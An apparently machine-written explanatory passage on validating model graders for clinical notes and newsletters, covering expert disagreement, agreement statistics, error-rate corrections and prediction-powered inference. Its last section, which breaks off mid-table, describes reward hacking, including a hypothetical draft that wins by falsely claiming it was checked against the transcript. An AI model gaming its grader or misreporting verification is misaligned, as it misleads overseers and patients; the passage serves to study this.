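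Models do much better on narrow questions about a story. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had people check a grader's verdicts on 100 samples, covering qualities such as completeness, genre, tone and whether the story followed the prompt. The grader matched the people's combined verdict 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The newsletter's developers could reasonably give a model questions like these and ask an editor which of two drafts reads better.

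### Deciding whether to release a clinical agent

Suppose the clinic's new version wins 51 of the 60 comparisons because its notes are shorter and clearer. In three of the comparisons, both notes omit a penicillin allergy. The doctors still have to choose one, and their choice counts as a win. The result is good evidence that the new version is better, but it doesn't show that one in twenty of its notes could lead to a dangerous prescription.

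The decision to release needs a standard that doesn't depend on the other version, such as "Every note records the patient's known allergies". Sixty notes may also be too few to check this. An agent that omits the allergy in 5% of notes would make no omissions in sixty cases about 5% of the time, and more often if some of the patients have no allergies. The clinic would do better to add cases in which the patient has a known allergy.

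Comparisons can test for a minimum standard if one of the two notes is an anchor, an example that doctors have already judged just good enough to sign. Egelandsdal and Færstad consider fixed anchors impractical for many university exams because the questions change each semester. The clinic's sixty cases stay the same, so its doctors could write an anchor for each. Nagl points out that nobody has tested anchored comparisons that also give a reason for each criterion.

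Even with an anchor, a doctor may prefer a well-organised note and overlook the missing allergy. A weighted average has a similar problem, because a high score for prose can offset the omission. The clinic should therefore check the mandatory criteria first and compare only the versions that meet them.

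## Experts as the reference standard, and what to do when they disagree

Developers check a grader's verdicts on clinical notes against a reference standard, which is a set of judgements or facts they already trust. For the dose recorded in a note, the standard can be the transcript of the consultation. For many other qualities of a note, the only standard is doctors' opinions, and doctors often disagree.

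### The regress

The problem has five steps:

1. The clinic should trust a model grader only if it has evidence that the grader's verdicts are right.
2. The evidence is that the verdicts agree with those of experts.
3. Experts disagree with each other about the same notes.
4. The grader's agreement with "experts" therefore depends on which experts the clinic asked and how it combined their verdicts.
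5. To show that it chose the right experts, the clinic would need another standard, and someone would have to check that one too.

This is a regress, because each answer raises the same question again. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, raise this problem about their own research on medical graders. When a model and a doctor disagree, the model may be right, and they see no way to test this without a definition of "correct" that doesn't depend on experts.

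The argument is weaker where a record can settle the matter, because step 2 is then false. Step 3 is a matter of degree, since experts disagree much less on some criteria than on others. Step 4 seems right, so a figure for agreement is informative only alongside a description of the experts and the method. Step 5 is the hardest to answer, but it applies to software too, because people write test suites and make mistakes in them, as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro show.

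### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians each judge the same 100 notes and each passes 90 of them:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| A fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 notes, which sounds good. But if each had passed 90% of the notes at random, they would both have passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

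Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure here reflects a real weakness, because the two clinicians mostly disagree about which notes are bad. Of the 16 notes that at least one clinician failed, both failed only four.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the clinicians had each passed 50 notes and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa can therefore fall as an agent improves, even if the clinicians are just as careful.

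Some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts. For the table above it is 0.85. The same 100 pairs of verdicts give 88%, 0.33 or 0.85, depending on the measure.

Gwet's coefficient can be high because the ratings hardly vary. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, clinicians rated treatment plans that list feared situations in order of difficulty. More than 95% of their ratings on each quality were 4 or 5 out of 5, and Gwet's coefficient ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. These ratings are some evidence that the plans were good, but little evidence that the clinicians would have agreed about a bad plan.

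### A report that clinicians can't agree

*Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, October 2026) reported that even expert clinicians struggle to agree on whether AI health advice is acceptable. The original study, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Journal of Medical Internet Research), was mainly meant to develop and try out a rubric that would work across different kinds of health content.

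Fifteen clinicians graded 250 outputs on ten qualities, such as accuracy, safety and empathy, using four-point scales. Yesil reports that average exact agreement between pairs of clinicians ranged from 30.8% to 53.4%. Merging the grades into broader categories raised agreement to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

The figures support a narrower claim than Yesil's. Advice was only part of the material, which also included images, videos, questions from medical education and documents that one doctor might send another. Fifty of the outputs were doctors' replies on Reddit, not AI output. Agreement rose when grades were merged, which suggests that many pairs differed by only one grade, although merging also makes it easier to agree by chance. Even with the broader categories, clinicians disagreed at least a fifth of the time, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use one clinician's grades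 as the standard.

### Model graders and doctors in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues tested model graders where expert time is especially scarce. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions they might ask a doctor, and local clinicians and five language models answered them. Six Rwandan doctors scored about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Two doctors scored each answer independently, then met with a supervising doctor to discuss any scores more than a point apart.

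Five model graders received the same rubric and four examples of human scores. The researchers called a grader equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Grader | Criteria matched (of 11) | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Mostly too harsh |
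| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Mostly too lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

Combining the graders into a panel helped little. A simple average of all five graders matched the doctors on one criterion. The best weighted average matched them on five criteria, but the researchers chose its weights to fit the same doctors' scores.

Even the four matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test compares averages. A grader that gave every answer the doctors' average score would pass without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. On individual answers, the models agreed with each other far more than with the doctors. The researchers measured this agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. It averaged 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.22 between a model and a doctor.

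All five graders missed demographic bias, which the rubric defined as bias based on factors such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the doctors marked some down. The doctors may have been wrong about some, but these graders found bias too rarely to be useful for detecting it.

The doctors also favored answers by fellow clinicians, with odds of giving a higher score 2.65 times as great as for answers by models. When model graders scored answers from their own model family, the largest equivalent figure was 1.66. Some of the doctors' preference may reflect useful local knowledge in the clinicians' answers, but any part that doesn't is a bias now built into the reference standard.

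A doctor's review cost $9.17 per answer, against about 12 cents for Claude, the most expensive automatic grader. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the study that produced the questions and answers, estimated the cost of checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers. Even at a tenth of the doctors' fee, the total was more than $13 million a year. At 12 cents an answer, it would be about $2 million. Doctors could realistically check only a sample, so a national service would need an automatic grader, even an imperfect one, for the rest.

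### Better agreement on clinical summaries

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had much better results with summaries of patients' records. They used the PDSQI-9, a nine-item rubric that includes accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and freedom from stigmatising language.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports a test of the rubric in which seven doctors trained together on example cases, then scored summaries from a set of 200, taking about ten minutes per summary. Croxford and colleagues later had OpenAI's o3-mini grade 40 of those summaries, giving it five scored examples first. The median of seven runs and the median of the doctors' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818. A run took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents.

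The doctors' own intraclass correlation was 0.867, but that describes the average of five doctors' scores, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. By the standard formula for this effect, the figure for one doctor would be about 0.57. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters, was almost the same, at 0.575. It was only 0.394 for accuracy and 0.146 for comprehensibility. Agreement on comprehensibility may have been so low because nearly all the summaries were easy to understand, so there was little difference for the doctors to agree about.

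*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, used a panel of three models to grade free-text answers. On 56 cases, the panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. The 95% confidence interval for the panel ran from 0.10 to 0.69, which is too wide to support the paper's conclusion that the panel can stand in for clinicians.

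The panel did worse on the 31 clinical notes, the part of the data closest to the clinic's work. Its agreement with the clinicians was 0.31, while the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.46. ROUGE-L, a simple program that measures how much of the wording matches a reference text, reached 0.45. Matching the clinicians' agreement with each other is also a low standard when they agree so little.

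### Why the results differ

The tasks were different. A grader with a patient's records can check a summary against them, but judging whether advice suits a Rwandan village takes knowledge that the rubric didn't supply. Williams and colleagues accept that a prompt with Rwandan guidelines and facts about local diseases might have narrowed the gap, but they didn't test one. The models they used as graders are also no longer the newest.

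The studies also used different grading scales. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an LLM judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories and matched the doctors' classification 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 did as well as doctors, used yes-or-no criteria written for each case. In their own study, doctors and models chose among five grades on criteria as broad as "logical reasoning".

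It also helps if the outputs vary widely in quality. The PDSQI-9's developers instructed models to put errors into many of the summaries, which made the good ones easier to distinguish. The outputs of two decent versions of an agent are harder to tell apart.

Finally, the studies measured different kinds of agreement. Suppose doctors give four notes scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a grader gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The type of intraclass correlation that Croxford and colleagues used would be a perfect 1, because the grader ranks and spaces the notes as the doctors do. The same grader would fail the Rwandan test for being too lenient. This matters in practice because o3-mini usually gave the same score as the doctors or one point more. Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them, which also hides leniency. Hidden leniency is a problem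 mainly when an agent has to reach a fixed score.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found this gap between measures within a single study. They compared six open-weight models with experts as graders of German clinical texts. On two sets of summaries, Gwet's agreement coefficient across all criteria was between 0.62 and 0.87. But replacing the experts with one of the better models changed 57.2% of the individual ratings, and it changed the winner in 41.7% of paired comparisons of discharge summaries. The model also rated the brevity of medical report summaries 1.3 points too high on average.

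When the experts were unanimous, the graders' average error was slightly smaller than on other items, but by one measure their verdicts differed most from the experts'. That measure compares whole distributions of verdicts, so it penalises any deviation more when all the experts chose the same grade. Even so, a wrong verdict on a unanimous case is harder to excuse as a difference of opinion.

### Four ways to settle on a standard

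The clinic could ask many doctors and use the majority verdict. As with a panel of graders, this helps most when the doctors' mistakes are independent. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used the majority verdict of seven doctors to decide a narrow question, whether a summary contains a particular fact. A single doctor agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.67, and a panel of ten models reached 0.81. When the standard is this clear, a model panel can probably replace a single doctor.

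Taking the majority view corrects mistakes only when there is a right answer. If 60% of doctors want a note to list the symptoms a patient doesn't have and 40% find such lists distracting, asking more doctors makes the majority more stable without making it more correct. It also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a note, seven doctors would need 70 hours in total to grade the clinic's sixty cases once.

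Another option is to let one accountable expert decide. This takes only one expert's time, and agreement then means agreement with that person. It suits the newsletter because the editor is responsible for its style, and "right for our readers" largely means what the editor would print. At the clinic, a lead doctor can decide that notes should be short, but whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on the doctor's approval. A grader built to match one doctor will also copy that doctor's blind spots. The clinic can at least check for drift by mixing some old notes into each new batch.

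Discussion can remove simple slips, since one doctor can point to a line in the transcript that the other missed. Williams and colleagues compare it to the way medical bodies write guidelines. But a senior or confident doctor can win an argument without being right, and the final scores don't show that the doctors disagreed. The researchers kept no record of what the Rwandan doctors changed, so we can't tell how much agreement came from evidence and how much from deference. They also dropped 18 cases that the doctors couldn't resolve, which were probably among the hardest to grade. Saving the independent scores before any discussion would avoid much of this with almost no extra work.

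The clinic could also record the spread, with labels such as "three of five doctors passed this note", which keeps information that a majority vote loses. In the German study, the experts had no overall preference in 8% of comparisons between discharge summaries, but the grader picked a winner every time. Williams and colleagues object that a spread shows the range of opinion, not which opinion is correct. If one doctor in five passes a note because they overlooked a missing allergy, that vote is a mistake and shouldn't count as a minority view. The clinic would also still need a rule for turning a 3–2 split into a decision.

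None of these methods fully removes the regress. In practice it stops when the doctors reach a fact that doesn't depend on their opinions, or a choice that someone has the authority to make. Later events can supply such facts. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for another study in Rwanda, has panels of three doctors judge decisions to refer patients for further care. They set one standard from the consultation alone and a second after seeing how the patient was 5 or 14 days later. The second still involves judgement, but the doctors have more evidence.

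### Errors and acceptable differences

Before choosing among these methods, the clinic should find out why its doctors disagree. A vote can outweigh one doctor's oversight, for instance, but it can't fix a badly worded criterion.

| Cause | Example | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | One doctor missed the allergy in the transcript | Correct it |
| Different information | Only one doctor opened the medication list | Give both the same sources and regrade |
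| Vague criterion | "The note is thorough" | Rewrite the criterion and regrade |
| Different strictness | Both see some repetition, but only one fails the note for it | Agree on a cut-off, with examples |
| Several acceptable answers | One doctor would repeat a test in two weeks, the other in four | Accept both, and fail answers outside the range |
| Unresolved medical dispute | Each doctor thinks the other's plan is unsafe | Mark it as disputed and follow a guideline if there is one |

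Even trained doctors can disagree a lot when criteria are vague. The doctors who tested the PDSQI-9 had to judge whether a patient's notes gave an opportunity to interpret the facts in the summary as well as repeat them. They were unanimous on only 8.5% of 117 summaries. The doctors seem to have understood the question differently from one another, so correcting individual labels would make little sense.

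To separate errors from acceptable differences, the clinic can show each doctor the transcript and the other's reasons. If one notices a fact they missed and changes their verdict, the disagreement came from an error, and there is one correct label. If neither changes their verdict, the clinic can ask each whether they would be content for a colleague to sign the version they didn't choose. If both would, the label should allow either verdict.

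If the clinic treats an acceptable difference as an error, the grader will penalise good notes, and developers will push the agent towards one doctor's habits for no medical reason. If it makes the opposite mistake, the grader will accept a note that omits an allergy.

In the kappa example, the two clinicians disagreed on 12 of the 100 notes. Suppose that one clinician had missed something on seven of these, and that both verdicts were reasonable on the other five. The clinic would correct the seven labels and test the grader on the 95 notes that have a single right verdict. It should report the other five separately, because leaving them out of the report would make the grader's task look easier than it is.

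The 88 notes on which the clinicians agreed need checking too. Both may have passed a note because neither noticed an omission, and a grader that caught it would then be marked wrong. A third doctor could review a sample of the agreed notes, along with every agreed note on which the grader gave a different verdict. The clinic needs accurate labels to correct the agent's pass rate for the grader's errors.

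## Measuring a grader's own errors

Once the doctors have settled their labels, the clinic can treat them as correct and count how often its model grader misjudges a note. Suppose the grader checks only whether a note includes everything important the patient said. The clinic wants to know whether it can trust the grader's verdicts and, given the grader's mistakes, what share of the agent's notes meet that criterion.

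### Separate notes for tuning and testing

*AI Evals* recommends dividing the labelled notes into three sets. The first, 10–20% of the total, supplies examples for the grader's prompt. The developers run the grader on the second set, 40–45%, study where its labels differ from the doctors', and rewrite the prompt. They use the rest only once, for a final test.

The final set matters because every rewrite fits the prompt more closely to the notes the developers keep looking at. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 40 bad notes, and each prompt would catch 70% of bad notes in the long run. If the prompts made independent mistakes, the luckiest would catch about 33 of the 40, or 83%. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model graders, also recommends that researchers decide on the threshold or the expected direction of a result before they look at the final set.

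*AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad outputs in both the second and third sets. The low end of its range of 100 to 200 labels per failure is too small for that. If each of these sets gets 45% of the labels, at least 133 labels are needed for each to have even 30 good and 30 bad outputs. Bad notes are also hard to collect. If 13% of notes omit something, the doctors would have to read about 600 to find 80 bad ones, 40 for each set.

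The developers can search for likely failures instead, but they shouldn't take them from the notes the grader has failed. That test set would contain only omissions the grader can detect, so the grader would look almost perfect.

### Why accuracy misleads

The test should produce two figures. Sensitivity is the share of good notes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad notes that it fails. (*AI Evals* counts an error as the "positive" result, so its true positive rate corresponds to specificity in this sense.)

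Plain accuracy combines the two and can hide a useless grader when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes are bad:

| Grader | Good notes passed (of 950) | Bad notes failed (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every note | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Compares the note with the transcript | 855 | 40 | 89.5% |

The second grader is less accurate but more useful, because it catches 80% of the bad notes. It also raises 95 false alarms, so about 70% of the notes it fails are fine. A clinic might accept that many false alarms when checking for missing allergies, but not when checking for repeated sentences.

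High accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between agents. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with the true labels 85% of the time could overstate one agent's pass rate by 15 percentage points and understate another's by 15. In the worst case, the grader is guaranteed to rank two agents correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 30 points. Two versions of the same agent probably make more similar mistakes, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to confirm this.

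### Correcting the pass rate

The grader passes some good notes and some bad ones, so

Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

True pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Suppose the clinic's grader passes 80% of notes, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 77%. Out of 1,000 notes, about 769 would be good and 231 bad. The grader would pass about 731 of the good notes and 69 of the bad ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

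With these error rates, the raw rate overstates the true rate below about 86% and understates it above that. It also understates changes, so a true improvement of 10 points appears as 6.5.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the specificity of 0.70 means the grader correctly rejected 14 of 20 bad notes, its 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.86. Using those two values in the formula gives corrected rates of 65% and 81%.

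Sensitivity is also estimated from a sample. Suppose the grader passed 38 of 40 good notes in the test, and the observed 80% comes from 1,000 notes. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a full interval of about 65% to 91%. Most notes are good, so a small error in sensitivity affects many of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining labels. For this grader, the best division is roughly three bad notes to every five good ones.

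They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected pass rate in that example is zero, and the formula cuts off the interval there. For the clinic's grader, 100 good and 100 bad notes would give an interval about 13 points wide, even with an unlimited number of graded notes.

The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J alongside any corrected rate. The clinic's grader has a J of 0.65. If J were 0.10, a one-point error in the observed rate would become a ten-point error in the corrected rate. When J is zero, the grader passes good and bad notes equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the pass rate.

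### How many labelled failures a small improvement needs

Suppose the clinic changes the agent's instructions and the observed pass rate rises from 80% to 82%. If the grader's error rates stayed the same, the true rate rose by about three points. But the new notes might contain omissions that are harder for the grader to spot. If that lowered its specificity from 0.70 to 0.60 and nothing else changed, the observed rate would rise to 82% without any improvement in the true rate.

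The clinic therefore has to measure specificity separately for each version. The table shows roughly how many labelled bad notes it needs per version before the 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero:

| True improvement | Specificity about 0.70 | Specificity about 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80 | 20 |
| 3 points | 230 | 60 |
| 2 points | 510 | 130 |

These are minimums because they assume a true pass rate near 77% and treat sensitivity and the observed rates as known exactly. At a specificity of 0.70, measuring sensitivity with the same precision would take about two and a half times as many good notes. Even then, the clinic would miss a real improvement of the stated size about half the time.

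*AI Evals* suggests using 30 to 50 bad notes. That is enough for the clinic to recognise a poor grader, but at a specificity of 0.70 it can't confirm an improvement of less than about six to eight points. Improving a weak grader helps more than collecting more labels for it, since raising specificity to 0.90 cuts the number of labels needed by about three-quarters.

Finding the larger numbers of bad notes would also make the grader unnecessary. About 23% of the notes are bad, so finding 230 at random means reading 1,000 notes for each version. Doctors who had read that many would already know the pass rate to within about three points. For a small change, the clinic would probably do better to have doctors compare pairs of notes directly.

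### Combining many grades with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses doctors' labels more efficiently. The grader judges a large number of notes, and the doctors label a small random sample that the grader also judges:

Estimated pass rate = grader's rate on the many notes + (doctors' rate − grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose the grader passes 80% of 5,000 notes. In a random sample of 100 other notes, it passes 84 and the doctors pass 81. The grader's pass rate seems to be three points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 3 = 77%. The doctors' labels alone would have given 81%, but the grader's higher pass rate on the sample suggests that those notes were unusually good.

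PPI++, a refinement, gives the grader a weight that depends on how well its verdicts track the doctors':

Estimated pass rate = doctors' rate on the sample + weight × (grader's rate on the many notes − its rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. The best weight for the clinic's grader is about 0.72. For a useless grader, the best weight is close to zero, so it adds little noise.

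Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI gives more precise estimates than the sensitivity and specificity correction when the labels come from a random sample and both samples are large. For the clinic's grader, these are the numbers of labels needed to estimate the pass rate to within five points, assuming an unlimited supply of graded notes:

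| Method | Doctors' labels |
|---|---|
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 309 |
| Doctors' labels alone | 273 |
| PPI | 164 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 145 |

The correction can do worse than using the labels alone, because it uses them to estimate the grader's error rates but ignores their direct evidence about the pass rate. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction to beat the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human votes between chatbot answers, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

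Unlike PPI, the correction doesn't require the labelled notes to have the same pass rate as the notes the clinic is measuring. Lee and colleagues simulated an agent with a true pass rate of 50% and labelled sets with pass rates from 25% to 75%. The correction remained unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the rates differed. This result depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. The clinic can therefore use a stock of bad notes to measure the grader, but it needs a fresh random sample for PPI.

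### Why a grader may save at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues found that the number of labels any method of this kind can save depends on the correlation, ρ, between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. Each label is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels used without a grader. They proved that when the grader is no more accurate than the agent it judges, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so each label is worth at most two, however many outputs the grader judges.

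For example, suppose an agent writes 100 notes, ten of which are bad, and a grader misjudges ten. In the best case, the grader catches all ten bad notes and wrongly fails ten good ones, so only half of its failing verdicts are correct. The squared correlation ρ² is then 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the grader. If the grader also passes some bad notes among its ten mistakes, the gain is smaller.

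The theorem depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The grader agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds | If it makes half as many mistakes as the agent has failures, the limit rises from two to four |
| Both the labels and the grader's verdicts are pass or fail | If the grader gives probabilities, a similar limit still applies to PPI++ |
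| People label a uniform random sample | Choosing the sample more cleverly may save more |
| The estimate is unbiased and ignores what each case contains | The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the content |

The first assumption is the most important. Dorner and colleagues restrict their argument to tasks where judging is about as hard as doing, and accept that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier. Checking a dose against a transcript is one such task.

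The clinic's grader agrees with the doctors on 89% of notes, while the agent succeeds on 77%, so the limit of two doesn't apply. But each label used with the grader is still worth only 1.9 labels without it. This saving can shrink as the agent improves. If the agent succeeded on 95% of notes and the grader's error rates stayed the same, each label would be worth only 1.4.

Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the value of a label stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem concerns the grader's accuracy relative to the agent's, so it also applies to newer graders and agents.

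Evidence on newer graders is mixed. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices on 68.34% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If two chatbots were evenly matched and the grader's mistakes were equally common in both directions, adding its labels to 100 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as 116 human labels alone. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when the grader would agree with people. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output.

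Stratified sampling most directly challenges the assumption of random sampling. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) divided outputs into ten groups by grader score, had humans label the same share of each group, and weighted the groups by size. The labeled sample therefore had about the same mix of high and low scores as the full set. On their main preference and question-answering tests, the best fixed correction then reduced the squared error by only another 1.00–5.27%, because the sampling had already used most of the information in the scores.

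Using a pilot round to decide how many labels to collect from each group helped on 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but on only one of eight preference tests. On the question-answering systems, the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. A more accurate estimate for each system didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

Liu and colleagues make a good case for starting with simple stratified sampling, but they don't overturn the limit. Dorner and colleagues had also tried combining stratified sampling with PPI, and it rarely did more than twice as well as stratified sampling alone. A good grader will probably reduce the labelling a clinic's doctors have to do by a third or a half, so a plan that depends on a tenfold reduction deserves scepticism.

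### Damaging answers on purpose

Developers can also test a grader by damaging outputs it has already scored. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* with HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of statements, deleted parts of answers or added irrelevant text, then measured how steeply the scores fell as they damaged more sentences.

The graders reliably caught reversals. The slopes were about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench (a steeper negative slope means scores fell faster). Padding had much less effect. Scores often fell by 25% only after irrelevant additions had altered more than 35% of sentences.

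The rubric may contribute to the error as much as the grader does. If every criterion only checks for useful content, a grader that follows the rubric exactly will still give full marks when irrelevant text is added to an answer that meets them all. The clinic could add a criterion against irrelevant material or use code to limit the answer's length. Deletions also need care, since removing a sentence should lower the score only if that sentence mattered.

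*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) changed the criterion and kept the answer the same. For each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model rewrote one criterion to require the opposite, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

This is consistent with the graders' success on reversed answers, because a reversed medical statement often sounds wrong in itself, and a grader with general knowledge can mark it down without paying much attention to the criterion. A reversed criterion tests whether the grader is applying the stated standard or just rewarding answers that seem good. Running both tests would be worthwhile.

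*Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, automates similar checks. It makes edits that preserve the meaning, which should leave the score unchanged, and edits that alter the meaning, which should change the score.

Damaging notes on purpose is an easy way to get labelled failures. The clinic could take 50 good notes, delete the patient's allergy from each and count how many the grader fails. However, the grader's specificity may be higher on these notes than on notes with real errors, because an agent's own omissions can be subtler, such as recording chest pain but leaving out that it occurs only during exercise. The specificity used in the correction should therefore come from real errors, though planted errors are best for finding the grader's blind spots.

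### When validation expires

Sensitivity and specificity describe one grader applied to one kind of output, so the clinic has to check them again when either changes:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New grader model or prompt | Run the new grader on the notes doctors have already labelled |
| New wording of a criterion | Relabel any notes it affects, then run the grader again |
| New agent model or instructions | Label a sample of the new agent's notes |
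| Different patients, but the same kinds of error | Draw a new random sample for PPI |
| Different patients and new kinds of error | Repeat the error analysis and collect new labels |

A new grader is the easiest change to check, because the doctors' labels remain valid. But if the clinic tries many graders on the same final test set, that set becomes another tuning set, and the clinic needs a new final test set.

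*When Rubrics Backfire* found that natural-looking rubric edits could pass standard validation on a benchmark and still lower the grader's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the kind of work the developers cared about. After even a small edit to its rubric, the clinic should therefore recheck its grader on its own notes rather than on a public benchmark.

A new agent is more troublesome, because its errors may differ from the old one's. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the grader. The figures are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

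| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| One correction shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Using separate labels for each model gave the right direction but tripled the size of the difference, and the interval still excluded the true value.

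Both models are small, and a grader with J near zero is an extreme case. But the shared correction also increased the error in mathematics, where J was moderate for both models and the difference in J could have been chance. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a large difference as a warning not to share the correction. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe, especially when the models are nearly tied.

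A grader trained specially for the task still needs these checks. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separately tests performance on newer models' answers, older models' answers and unfamiliar questions.

A change in users can invalidate the results even when the software stays the same. If the clinic starts seeing sicker patients, more notes may fail, but the grader might catch each kind of omission as often as before. The old sensitivity and specificity would then still work in the correction. But if the clinic starts treating children, the agent may make errors that the adult test set never contained, and the old specificity doesn't measure how often the grader will catch them.

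*AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks, as well as after major changes, incidents or a surge in complaints. Between these reviews, it recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones. The clinic should include some random notes in each weekly batch to track the failure rate. At the current rate, 20 random notes a week would include only four or five bad ones. It would take about a month to collect 20 bad notes, and nearly a year to collect the 230 needed to confirm a three-point improvement.

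## What happens when an agent is optimised against its grader

The clinic measured its grader's error rates on notes that nobody had chosen for their scores. Those rates may stop applying once the clinic uses the scores to choose or improve notes, because optimising for high scores also favours notes that the grader overrates. With enough optimisation, scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. When a model learns to exploit a grader during training, researchers usually call it reward hacking.

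Suppose the agent writes several drafts of each note and the grader picks the one it scores highest. The grader scores 99% of drafts correctly, and their scores are spread evenly between 60 and 90. The other 1% have no treatment plan and deserve 40, but the grader gives them 100 because they end by claiming that someone has checked the note against the transcript.

This grader is good at measuring, since it overstates the average quality of the drafts by only 0.6 points. It becomes worse at choosing as the number of drafts grows:

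| Drafts per note | Chance that a faulty draft wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 75 | 75 |
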